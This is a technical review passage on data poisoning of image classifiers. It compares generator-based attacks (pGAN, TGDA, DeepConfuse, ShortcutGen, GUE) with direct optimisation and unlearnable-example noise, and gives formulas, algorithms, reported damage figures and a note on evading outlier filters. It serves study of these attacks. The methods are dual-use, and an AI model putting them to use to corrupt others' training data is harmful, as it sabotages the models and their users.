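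The timings also suggest why the datasets differ. On MNIST, the direct gradient method's time shrinks almost in proportion to the clean group, so evaluating clean images takes up nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, cutting the group from 100 images to 10 saves only 321 of 581 seconds. At that rate, an empty group would still leave about 224 seconds, assuming the number of rounds stays the same. The 3,073 training updates in each round presumably take up this time, and a smaller clean group doesn't reduce them. The generator avoids these updates, so it stays faster on CIFAR-10 whatever the size of the group.

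*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022), repeats the speed-up factor of 239 without giving the group size used to reach it. The survey pairs that factor, which comes from CIFAR-10, with accuracy losses from MNIST, where the largest speed-up was 89, so a reader would infer a trade-off that no single experiment produced. It also miscalculates the losses by subtracting the poisoned accuracy from 100% instead of from the clean accuracy.

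### A baseline without finite differences

The remaining factor of 18 is still relative to finite differences, which automatic differentiation makes unnecessary. Muñoz-González and colleagues published their back-gradient attack, which uses automatic differentiation, five months after the generator appeared.

By the rule of thumb from the previous section, one round on CIFAR-10 with 10 clean images takes the equivalent of about 37,000 forward passes with finite differences and about 26 with automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation therefore reduces the work by a factor of roughly 1,400.

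Graphics cards handle small jobs inefficiently, so the running time would fall by much less. But with even a fiftieth of the saving, the direct gradient method's time would fall from 259.6 seconds to about 9, making it faster than the generator. This is an estimate, and Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

A generator used in this way has no obvious speed advantage per round. Each round of its loop already includes a training update on the poison and a backward pass over the clean group. The generator then adds a backward pass through the autoencoder, where automatic differentiation would add a Hessian-vector product for one image, and neither addition is large. The generator could still be faster overall if it needed fewer rounds, for instance because the autoencoder changes many pixels together in a sensible way. The authors do not report the number of rounds.

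### One poison and an already trained victim

The damage figures, like the times, need careful interpretation because each attack uses a single poisoned image on an already trained model. In Yang and colleagues' pseudocode, the victim model returns to its original weights at the start of every round, so the 16.59% on MNIST is its accuracy after one training step on one poisoned image.

That step must have been large, since the mislabelled digit alone cut accuracy to about 70%. The authors give no separate step size for the victim. They use α for both its training step and the pixel changes, and the only value they mention is 0.1.

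Ordinary training weakens the effect of a single poisoned sample in two ways. First, the training program usually averages the gradient over a batch of images, so in a batch of 100 the poison would supply about a hundredth of one step. Second, later steps repair the damage. In the one-weight example, each later step on the clean point closes a tenth of the remaining gap that the poison opened, so after ten steps the weight recovers from 0.6 to 0.86 and the clean loss falls from 0.080 to below 0.010.

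The authors expected regular retraining at larger scale to weaken the attack. They had in mind embedded systems that collect input data and retrain on it, such as speech recognisers on phones. Their test would represent such a system fairly well if the system updated itself on single samples with large steps, but it is much less informative about a model that trains once on a big dataset.

Later experiments show how much the result depends on step size. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes over the data, then fed it one poisoned batch, capping the gradient's size to imitate practical systems. Accuracy fell by about 11 points, from 83.38% to 72.07%, whereas the generator's single image had lowered LeNet's accuracy by 50 points. The models differ, so step size may not explain the whole gap.

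Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, tested the direct gradient method in the same single-poison setting. They started the attack with a step size close to the victim's final step size in normal training, because large steps shift a model significantly by themselves. The direct gradient method and a plain mislabelled image then raised the test error by only about 8%, even after 50 rounds of training on the poison. They did not test the generator, but it had never clearly beaten the direct gradient method on accuracy, so there is little reason to expect it to do better with small steps.

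Some single-poison attacks did damage even with small steps. Zhao and Lao made a poison by strengthening the features of an image's true class, removing those of a second class, and labelling the image as that second class. The attacker needs only the gradients of the fixed victim's outputs with respect to the pixels, without trial updates or a second network. The poison raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 20% to about 70% within 20 rounds of training. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, it cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much larger network, from 74.87% to 6.73%. A simpler method that takes less computation can therefore produce results as dramatic as the generator's. In these runs, too, the victim trained only on poison during the attack.

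Poisons can lose their effect when they are mixed with clean data. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 optimised poisons to 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights on the mixture. Over five repetitions, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the error of a simple linear classifier rose from 2% to 4.3%. The share of poisons was far larger than one in MNIST's 60,000 images, and the attackers had computed their gradients through many training steps instead of one.

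Yang and colleagues never trained a model on a mix of clean images and their generator's output, so the generator's attack strength in that setting is unknown. Five years later, the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) credited them with speeding up poison generation, but still considered it an open problem to find indiscriminate attacks on deep networks that are scalable, effective and practical.

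## Can a generator make a small share of injected samples do damage?

A harder test for a generator is an injection attack on a victim model that trains from scratch on mostly clean data. Generators built for this setting lower accuracy by roughly one to six percentage points at a poisoning fraction of 3%. They do far more damage to neural networks than back-gradient optimisation does, and they take much less time, but several methods that don't use a generator now do even more damage.

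### pGAN

In 2019 Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced pGAN, which trains three networks together:

- The generator G turns random noise z into an image, and the attacker gives that image a chosen label, such as 5.
- The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image with this label is genuine.
- The classifier K stands in for the victim model. It trains on a mixture in which a share λ of the samples are poisons and the rest are clean images from all classes.

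With E for an average over samples, x for a genuine image and L for the classifier's loss, the objective has two parts:

J_D = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

J_K = −(λ · E[L(G(z))] + (1 − λ) · E[L(x)])

The full problem combines them:

min over G, max over D and K: α · J_D + (1 − α) · J_K

J_D is high when the discriminator separates genuine images from poisons, and J_K is high when the classifier's training loss is low. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise J_D, the classifier to raise J_K, and the generator to lower the weighted sum of the two. The weight α (not a step size here) sets how much the attacker prioritizes avoiding detection over harming the classifier. At α = 1, pGAN is an ordinary generative adversarial network and produces convincing 5s. At α = 0.1, the classifier's term counts nine times as much as the discriminator's.

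In pGAN's image experiments, the discriminator and the classifier each take four training steps for every generator step. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator updates, so one backward pass through the classifier shows how each pixel affects the loss. Attackers compute adversarial examples the same way, and the method doesn't require the mixed second derivative or the inverse Hessian.

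This saves a lot of computation, but it changes the goal. The generator learns to make poisons on which the classifier has a high loss, whereas the attacker wants a high loss on clean images. The one-weight model from earlier sections shows that raising a poison's loss can reduce its effect on the model. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a poison with x = 0.5 and label 1 has a loss of 0.125, and a training step on it moves the weight to 1.025. Lowering x to 0 quadruples the poison's loss to 0.5, but the derivative with respect to the weight is then (0 − 1) × 0 = 0, so a training step on it leaves the weight unchanged.

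Muñoz-González and colleagues found that generators trained with a small share λ made weaker poisons. They explain that a small λ gives the classifier's term little influence compared with the discriminator's, and they advise a large λ even when the attacker expects to inject few poisons. But their printed training algorithm leaves λ out of the generator's update, so the explanation fits the formula better than the algorithm.

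### Detectability in two dimensions

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated the effect of α with a small example. They sampled 500 green and 500 blue points from two slightly overlapping Gaussian distributions in the plane. They then attacked logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, using poisoned points that were all labeled green.

At α = 1, the poisons covered the same area as the green points. As α fell, they moved towards the region where green and blue overlap, and at α = 0.2 most of them were still plausible as green points. At α = 0, they were far from both that region and the genuine green points. A linear classifier's loss on a point labelled green keeps growing as the point moves further into the blue side, and without the discriminator nothing stops the generator from placing points ever further away.

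The team then trained a new classifier on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones, without filtering out unusual points. Poisons generated with no weight on detection (α = 0) shifted the dividing line a long way, but those generated with any weight on it had very little effect. The team thinks the effect was small partly because the problem is simple, since a model with two features and two nearly separate classes is hard to disturb.

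### Damage on pairs of image classes

The main experiments used deep networks and two classes at a time, either the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST or sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The poisoned images were labelled as 5s in MNIST and as ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST. Before the victim model was trained, a filter compared each image with trusted images of its class and discarded those too far from their nearest neighbours. The threshold was set to keep 95% of genuine images.

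At α = 0.1, the strongest setting tested on these images, poisons making up 40% of the training set raised the error on MNIST from 2.5% to more than 12%. The error on Fashion-MNIST started at 4.75% and rose less. The filter hardly helped. For α of 0.1 or more, it discarded a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine images, because the generator seldom produced unusual-looking examples. Some of the fake ankle boots looked like high-top sneakers, as did some of the real ones.

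However, 40% is not a small share, and the attackers controlled even more of the targeted class. They replaced genuine 5s instead of adding to them, to keep both classes at 500 training images, so 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were poisons.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with label flipping, which gives genuine images a wrong label. They expected plain label flipping to do more damage if nobody filtered the data, but to be easier to detect. For a fairer comparison, they flipped the labels of only the images closest to the average image of the other class. pGAN raised the error more than this restricted label flipping did. Label flipping made the classifier confuse 3s and 5s in both directions, while pGAN mainly made it misclassify 3s as 5s.

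They tried a smaller share of poisons, 4%, in a test with all ten digits and 10,000 training images. The share of 3s that the victim model classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, but overall error rose only slightly. This is expected because 3s are about a tenth of the test set, so a 12-point rise in their error adds about 1.2 points to the overall error. The attack was also more concentrated than the 4% suggests, because all 400 poisons were labelled 5 and there were roughly 1,000 images of each digit.

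Larger training sets weakened the attack. With the share of poisons fixed at 20%, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern for two older attacks, including back-gradient optimisation, at 3% poisons. Strong results on a subsample of MNIST are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on the full dataset.

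### TGDA

Lu and colleagues' own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent or TGDA, uses a generator but keeps the attacker's real goal, a high loss on clean validation images. The generator is a network with weights θ. It takes some of the training images X, together with their labels, and outputs a set of poisons P = G_θ(X) with the same labels. The attacker updates θ with the implicit formula from the section on slow methods, extended by one application of the chain rule:

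dL(V, w)/dθ = −(∂P/∂θ)ᵀ · [∂²L/∂P∂w] · H⁻¹ · ∇L(V, w)

The new factor, ∂P/∂θ, converts the gradient with respect to the poisons' pixels into the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. Lu and colleagues call the whole expression the total derivative because it includes how the poisons change the victim model. They use conjugate gradients to compute the product with H⁻¹.

The attack runs as follows:

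1. Train the generator to reproduce training images, and train the victim on clean data.
2. Pass the chosen images and labels through the generator to get poisons.
3. Update θ once in the direction that raises the clean loss.
4. Train the victim for 20 steps on the clean data and the poisons.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 200 passes over the data, then use the final generator to make the poisons.

The attacker adjusts the same weights θ whether the attack uses a thousand poisoned samples or ten thousand, so the running time does not grow with the poisoning fraction, whereas that of back-gradient optimisation does.

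Steps 1 and 4 both matter. When the generator started untrained, the drop on a three-layer MNIST network shrank from 1.50 to 0.57 points, and the poisons no longer looked like digits. When the victim never retrained during the attack, the drop was only 0.02 points. Reversing the balance to 20 generator updates per victim update gave a slightly stronger attack (1.71 points) but took ten times as much computation.

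### TGDA's results at 3%

The table shows how many points of accuracy each attack removed on the full MNIST dataset, along with the attack's running time where Lu and colleagues report it. They retrained every victim model from scratch on the clean data plus 3% poisoned samples.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
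| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

On the neural networks, TGDA was 16 to 29 times as fast as back-gradient optimisation and did 4 to 12 times as much damage. A poor run of back-gradient optimisation is unlikely to explain the difference in damage, because *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) had already reported that its effect on neural networks was less than one point.

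The 15 hours average about 43 seconds for each of the 1,260 poisons, compared with 11 minutes for back-gradient optimisation. Yang and colleagues' generator needed under four seconds for an MNIST poison, but it worked against a single training step, whereas TGDA accounts for repeated retraining. The times in the table exclude the generator's pre-training.

The generator may account for only part of the speed. TGDA differs from back-gradient optimisation in using a generator and in how it computes gradients, and the implicit formula by itself gives gradients for many poisoned samples at once. None of the ablations Lu and colleagues describe replaces the generator with directly optimised images, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributes.

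pGAN's results are respectable given its simpler objective. When Lu and colleagues changed TGDA to maximise the victim's training loss, as pGAN does, it stopped working: the accuracy of the three-layer network rose by 0.03 points and that of the convolutional network by 0.42. One possible reason for pGAN's better result is that it starts from noise and can give the label 5 to something close to a 3. TGDA starts from correctly labelled images and keeps their labels.

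On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with MetaPoison, a 2020 method designed for targeted attacks, which they adapted to lower overall accuracy. MetaPoison unrolls two training steps and averages over 24 models. TGDA did more damage but took longer. Against ResNet-18, TGDA lowered accuracy by 5.54 points in 162 hours and MetaPoison by 2.05 points in 108 hours. Against a small convolutional network, TGDA lowered accuracy by 4.29 points in 42 hours and MetaPoison by 1.13 points in 35 hours. TGDA ran on eight graphics cards, each working on an eighth of the data, so 162 hours of elapsed time would mean almost 1,300 hours of computing.

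These drops are small compared with the collapse to below 20% accuracy that unlearnable examples cause when no clean images remain. Still, a 3% share of poisons more than doubled the error rate of both networks, from 5.05% to 10.59% for ResNet-18 and from 0.87% to 1.98% for the MNIST convolutional network. Neural networks withstand much cruder attacks well. Label flipping lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only about 0.1 points, even with as many mislabelled images as clean ones.

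The ability to make more poisons with no extra effort is of limited use. In later tests by the same team, raising TGDA's poisoning fraction from 3% to 10% increased the accuracy drop on ResNet-18 from 5.54 to only 6.28 points. At 100%, with 33 times as many injected images as at 3%, the drop was 17.21 points, about three times as large.

### A better approximation of the curvature

Computing the inverse Hessian is the slowest part of TGDA, and it also adds error because the attacker stops the conjugate gradient method long before it converges. Liao and colleagues replaced this computation with KFAC, a layer-by-layer approximation.

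For a layer with d₁ outputs and d₂ inputs, KFAC needs two small matrices. A is the average product of the layer's inputs with themselves, and B is the same average for the gradients at the layer's outputs. To multiply a vector by the approximate inverse, the program arranges the vector as a matrix M with the shape of the layer's weights and computes

B⁻¹ · M · A⁻¹

A layer with 784 inputs and 200 outputs has 156,800 weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have about 25 billion entries. A and B together have about 655,000 entries. The program inverts them directly instead of running an iterative solver at every update of the generator. A small constant added to the diagonals keeps the inversion stable.

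The poisoning experiments closely follow those on TGDA, with a 3% poisoning fraction, 20 victim updates per generator update and 200 passes over the data. The generators have similar architectures but take random noise as input instead of training images. Liao and colleagues compare against BOME, a method that avoids second derivatives, and report the following drops, averaged over five runs.

| Victim model | TGDA with the Hessian | TGDA with KFAC | BOME |
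|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) |
| Multi-layer network, MNIST | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) |

KFAC made the attack stronger and faster in all three cases. BOME took about the same time as KFAC but did roughly as much damage as ordinary TGDA. An attacker could therefore get most of the time saving without using curvature, but would lose the additional damage that KFAC provides.

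Both versions are approximate in practice, so the one that approximates the Hessian can still outperform the one that uses the Hessian itself. Liao and colleagues measured the errors on a linear regression problem with 500 weights and 100 samples. The relative error was about 8% for ten iterations of conjugate gradients and less than 1% for KFAC. This test favours KFAC, which in theory matches the Hessian exactly for a linear model with squared error, so it doesn't establish how accurate KFAC is on a deep network.

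The CIFAR-10 result is also weaker than it looks. The rerun of TGDA lowered accuracy by 2.04 points, less than half the 4.29 points that Lu and colleagues reported for a similar network. Even the KFAC version did not reach the older figure. The victim's clean accuracy also differed (64.30% instead of 69.44%), as did the generators' inputs. The improvement is more convincing on MNIST, where the rerun reproduced the original drops almost exactly. The poisoning tests did not include ResNet-18.

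### Stronger attacks without a generator

The attacks that have beaten TGDA by the widest margins optimise the poisons directly. Gradient Canceling, the method Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) present in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoids most of the bilevel problem by choosing the victim's final weights in advance. It edits a trained model's weights until the model performs badly, then looks for poisons that would make training stop at those weights.

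Training can stop only where the average gradient is zero, so the poisons have to cancel the gradient of the clean data. With g(C) and g(P) for the average gradients of the clean data and the poisons at the chosen weights, and p for the poisoning fraction, the attacker solves

choose P to minimise ½ ‖g(C) + p · g(P)‖²

The weights stay fixed, so the attacker never retrains the model while adjusting the poisons. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

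In the one-weight model, suppose the attacker wants training to end at w = 0.6. At that weight, the clean point (x = 1, label 1) contributes a gradient of −0.4, and a poison with label 0 contributes 0.6x². If there is one poison for every clean point, poisons at x = 0.82 cancel the clean gradient. With fewer poisons, each one has to be more extreme, so at a poisoning fraction of 3% the attacker needs x = 4.7.

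For classifiers, extreme values help only up to a point. With two classes and a linear model, a poison's pull along the direction of the weights never exceeds about 0.28, whatever its pixels. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.14, no attack can reach the chosen weights with a poisoning fraction below 50%. For the neural networks in the experiments, the two-class version of this formula gave thresholds of 98% or more. For ten classes, Lu and colleagues could prove only a bound about a quarter as high, which is still far above 3%. An attack at 3% therefore can't reach its target weights, but it can still move the model far enough toward them to do considerable damage.

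| Victim model, 3% poisons | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, pixels in the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | – |

The last column matters because an attacker who uploads ordinary image files cannot use pixel values outside the normal range. On MNIST, this restriction removed a third to a half of the damage, though Gradient Canceling still did more damage than TGDA. The KFAC generator's 3.99 points on a similar MNIST network are slightly above the restricted attack's 3.25, so a generator can still do damage comparable to that of the restricted attack.

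The restriction to valid pixels seems to matter much more on CIFAR-10. When Engstrom and colleagues imposed it and let the attacker alter 2.5% of the training images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Under the same restriction, their own attack lowered accuracy by 14 points, to below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data.

Their attacker has more freedom than TGDA's because the optimisation also adjusts the poisons' labels and can spread a label over several classes. Even so, their result means an attacker can coordinate a large set of poisons without a generator.

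*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports the most extreme result. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the training data reduced a neural network to random guessing. The attack starts with the harmful gradients that an attacker would send if they could interfere with training directly, then constructs data points that produce similar gradients. A data point's gradient depends on the model's current weights, so an attacker who cannot follow the victim's training would presumably do much less damage.

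## How does a generator alter a whole training set?

A generator can do much more damage when it perturbs every training image, because no clean data remain to correct the victim model. In their own papers, the strongest versions of the four generators described here cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers to between 6% and 29%. The generators are trained differently, but all four work because the victim learns the added pattern and largely ignores the image.

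### DeepConfuse

In 2019, Feng, Cai and Zhou, in *Learning to Confuse*, introduced DeepConfuse, an encoder-decoder network that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G_θ(x), where θ stands for the generator's weights. Its last layer computes

G_θ(x) = ε · tanh(u)

where u is the raw output for a pixel. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no change can exceed the perturbation bound ε. With ε = 8/255, a raw output of 2 changes the pixel by about 7.7 brightness steps.

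The attacker's problem is the bilevel problem for the perturbation setting, with the generator's weights in place of the pixels:

choose θ to maximise Σ L(x, w\*), where w\* minimises Σ L(x + G_θ(x), w)

Both sums run over the training images. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged under the obvious approximation, which alternates between updating the victim once on perturbed images and updating the generator once to raise the victim's clean loss.

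One difficulty, as with a single poison, is that the gradient of the clean loss with respect to θ is zero as long as w stays fixed. A second likely difficulty is that both networks keep changing. The victim's weights at any moment reflect noise from many earlier versions of the generator, so its clean loss is a poor guide to how the current noise would affect a victim trained on it from the start.

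DeepConfuse deals with both difficulties by simulating complete training runs:

1. Start a surrogate with new random weights and freeze the generator.
2. Train the surrogate on perturbed images, and record its weights w_i and the batch of images at every step.
3. Go back through the record. At each step, perturb the recorded batch with the current generator and take a trial training step, w′ = w_i − α · ∂L(x + G_θ(x), w_i)/∂w.
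4. Adjust θ in the direction that raises L(x, w′), the clean loss after the trial step, then discard w′.
5. At the end of the record, return to step 1 with a new surrogate.

Feng and colleagues call the trial step a pseudo-update. It makes the clean loss depend on θ through the same one-step formula that the direct gradient method approximates. The recorded weights stay fixed while the generator changes. Each generator update accounts for only one step of the victim's training, but the updates cover every stage of that training.

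Recording the weights at every step takes a lot of memory, so a second version keeps two copies of the generator. During a run, a fixed copy makes the surrogate's training data while the other copy receives the updates, and the updated copy replaces the fixed one at the end. Feng and colleagues took this idea from reinforcement learning, where programs often compute training targets with a separate, slowly changing copy of a network. They simulated 500 training runs, which takes days on one graphics card.

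| Dataset | Bound ε | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after perturbed training | Labels predicted from test noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 72.98% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 93.00% |

The MNIST result is the most dramatic, but its bound allows changes of 77 brightness steps out of 255, which people can easily see. Accuracy dropped suddenly once ε passed 0.15. On the two ImageNet classes, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the victim had learned almost nothing useful, although its accuracy varied by about 11 points between runs. The CIFAR-10 bound is close to the usual 8/255, so its result is the best guide to what the method can do with changes that are hard to see.

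For the last column, Feng and colleagues tested each victim on only the noise that the generator made for each test image. On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy was 72.98% on the noise alone but only 28.77% on the clean images, because it had learned to classify by the noise.

The generator receives no label when it makes noise, so it must recognise an image's class from the picture to produce noise that reveals that class. It therefore works as a classifier that encodes its prediction in the pixels.

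The 0.25% accuracy also needs explaining, since random guessing would score about 10%. Feng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbed MNIST images and plotted its weights. The weights pointed the opposite way from those of a classifier trained on clean digits and were largest in the corners, where digits have no strokes. In such a model, the strokes of a 3 lower the score for 3, so it consistently gives wrong answers on images without the noise.

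### Error-minimising and error-maximising noise

Two later methods optimise the noise for each image separately, and they are the usual yardsticks for generators. Huang and colleagues make error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on the training images:

choose w and every δ to minimise Σ L(x + δ, w), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

They alternate between training a surrogate and adjusting each image with the update

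x ← x − a · sign(∂L(x, w)/∂x)

where a is a small step size, and clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. They stop when the surrogate's error on the perturbed images falls below a threshold. The surrogate should get fewer training steps than in ordinary training. If it had already learned to recognise the objects, its loss would be low without any noise, and the optimisation would have little reason to add a new pattern.

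The class-wise form of this noise, which uses one fixed pattern per class, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.42%, compared with 19.93% for a separate perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-100, class-wise noise lowered accuracy to 3.95%, compared with 14.81% for separate perturbations. A shared pattern is easier for the victim to learn but also easier to discover, because anyone who obtains one original image can subtract it from the perturbed version and then remove the pattern from the rest of the class.

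To make error-maximising noise, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* takes a surrogate already trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts each image for 250 steps to raise, rather than lower, the surrogate's loss. This replaces the bilevel problem with an ordinary adversarial-example attack on every image. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise and 6.25% of test images.

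*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* attributes this to the features that the noise adds. When the attack pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat", the picture gains fine details that networks associate with cats, but it keeps the label "dog". The victim learns that these details mean "dog" and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Victims confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked. Changing each image's label to the wrong class that the attack had pushed it towards raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

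The choice of wrong class matters when there are many classes. On the full ImageNet dataset, the victim's accuracy was 36.63% when the noise just raised the loss, and 1.45% when it pushed each class towards one fixed wrong class. Without a fixed target, the attack tended to push images into a few classes.

### Why victims learn the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property that all these perturbations share. They trained a linear model on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. The model fitted DeepConfuse's noise and error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy, and one kind of error-maximising noise with 91.5%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of model reached only 49.9%. The noise is much easier to classify than the images, so the victim model can reduce its training loss quickly by relying on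 it. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in real use.

A model with two inputs shows why this ruins test accuracy. The model predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises the squared error. x₁ represents the object, and equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. x₂ is a spare pixel, which is 0 in clean images. Training on clean images gives w₁ = 0.8, and the sign of the output is correct for 90% of images.

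Now a protector sets x₂ to 0.1 × y in every training image. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10 fit every label exactly, while any weight on x₁ would cause errors. On clean test images, where x₂ is 0, the trained model always outputs 0 and does no better than chance.

The example also explains why accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments stayed high until no clean images were left, then suddenly collapsed. If a tenth of the training images keep x₂ = 0, the best fit has w₁ ≈ 0.19. This weight is much smaller than 0.8, but only the sign of the output matters, so accuracy on clean images returns to 90%.

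Real perturbations change each pixel only slightly but cover thousands of pixels. Suppose a pattern raises or lowers each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255. If a linear detector's weights all have magnitude 0.01 and signs that match the pattern, the pattern increases the detector's output by 0.01 × 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. The original image's values don't follow the pattern's signs, so their contributions to the output largely cancel.

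Yu and colleagues then tested whether simple noise alone is enough. They picked a random point for each class, scattered samples around it, enlarged each number into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the result down. This takes seconds and requires no surrogate, gradients or knowledge of the images. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 13.54%. When they instead gave each pixel its own number, the random cropping and flipping in ordinary training kept accuracy high.

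If random patterns bring accuracy close to guessing, low accuracy doesn't show that a generator, or any other optimised method, produces anything more sophisticated. A generator still has one practical advantage, because the random patterns work only if the protector knows each image's label.

Later work supports the shortcut explanation in part. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test on autoregressive noise, in which a rule determines each pixel from its neighbours. A linear model fitted this noise with 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images, yet the noise still makes data unlearnable. A shortcut therefore has to be easy for the victim's architecture to learn, and convolutional networks readily learn such local rules.

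They also tested whether victim models really fail to learn features from the images. They froze all of a victim's layers except the last and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. An untrained network given the same treatment reached 35.97% accuracy. Victims of error-minimising noise reached at most 39.56%, so they had learned almost no reusable features. Victims of error-maximising noise reached 69.99%. These models had learned real visual features but attached the wrong labels to them, which agrees with the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*.

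Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise a different objection. Linear models trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still classify more than 30% of clean test images correctly, whereas deep networks can fall to about 10%. If linear shortcuts fully explained the effect, linear models should be harmed at least as much. They propose mutual information as a better measure. It captures how much a network's internal features for a perturbed image reveal about its features for the clean version. Across the methods they tested, larger drops in mutual information went with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

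The mutual information measure predicts damage fairly well and may be compatible with the shortcut explanation. A victim model that responds mainly to the noise will have different features for the same image with and without the noise, so a shortcut should produce low mutual information. The experiments also show that depth matters, since deeper networks can amplify a small pattern until it outweighs the picture.

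### ShortcutGen

ShortcutGen, which van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, introduced, aims directly for a shortcut. Its generator minimises the loss of a surrogate whose random starting weights w₀ never change:

choose θ to minimise Σ L(x + G_θ(x), w₀)

In each training step, the generator perturbs a batch of images, the surrogate classifies them, and the training program adjusts θ so that the surrogate gives the correct class a higher probability. This method trains only one network and no longer requires solving a bilevel problem. Training takes hours, compared with days for DeepConfuse.

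Van Vlijmen and colleagues use an untrained surrogate network. They first tried a well-trained one, but it lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%. They suggest that a trained surrogate leads the generator to use features that generalise. The loss function makes this plausible. A trained surrogate already recognises a clean bird, so its loss starts low, and the easiest way to lower it further is to make the bird look more typical. A victim trained on these slightly exaggerated images still learns to recognise birds.

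A random surrogate gets almost no information about the class from the picture. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. The generator therefore has to supply nearly all the evidence for the right class. For a picture of a bird, the easiest way is to add a pattern that the random network happens to classify as "bird", which need not look like a bird. Victim models also begin training with random weights, so van Vlijmen and colleagues expected them to learn such patterns early. Error-maximising noise, by contrast, needs a trained surrogate because it uses real features from other classes.

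Van Vlijmen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 60 passes over the perturbed CIFAR-10 images and recorded its final accuracy and its highest accuracy during training.

| Method | Final accuracy | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94.09% | 94.17% |
| DeepConfuse | 13.34% | 32.55% |
| ShortcutGen, basic version | 10.45% | 60.96% |
| ShortcutGen, with augmentation | 36.04% | 39.19% |
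| ShortcutGen, both combined | 6.42% | 41.02% |

With the basic version, the victim reached 61% accuracy after four passes and then lost almost all of that accuracy. It evidently learned something about the objects before it depended on the noise, so a trainer who kept the early model would have a usable classifier. Van Vlijmen and colleagues traced this to the cropping and flipping in the victim's training, which disturb the pattern. They therefore applied similar changes to the images while training the generator, which lowered the peak but left the final accuracy much higher. Merging the two kinds of noise by keeping the larger value at each pixel gave the lowest final accuracy in the table, though DeepConfuse still had the lowest peak.

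### GUE

ShortcutGen avoids simulating the victim by ignoring what happens after training begins. Game Unlearnable Example (GUE) accounts for the victim's response. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) describes the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The attacker leads by perturbing the training set, and the victim follows by training on it. At an equilibrium, the victim has responded as well as it can, and no other perturbation would give the attacker a better result.

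Liu and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under two assumptions:

- the victim's weights stay within a fixed, bounded range;
- the loss functions change continuously with the images and the weights.

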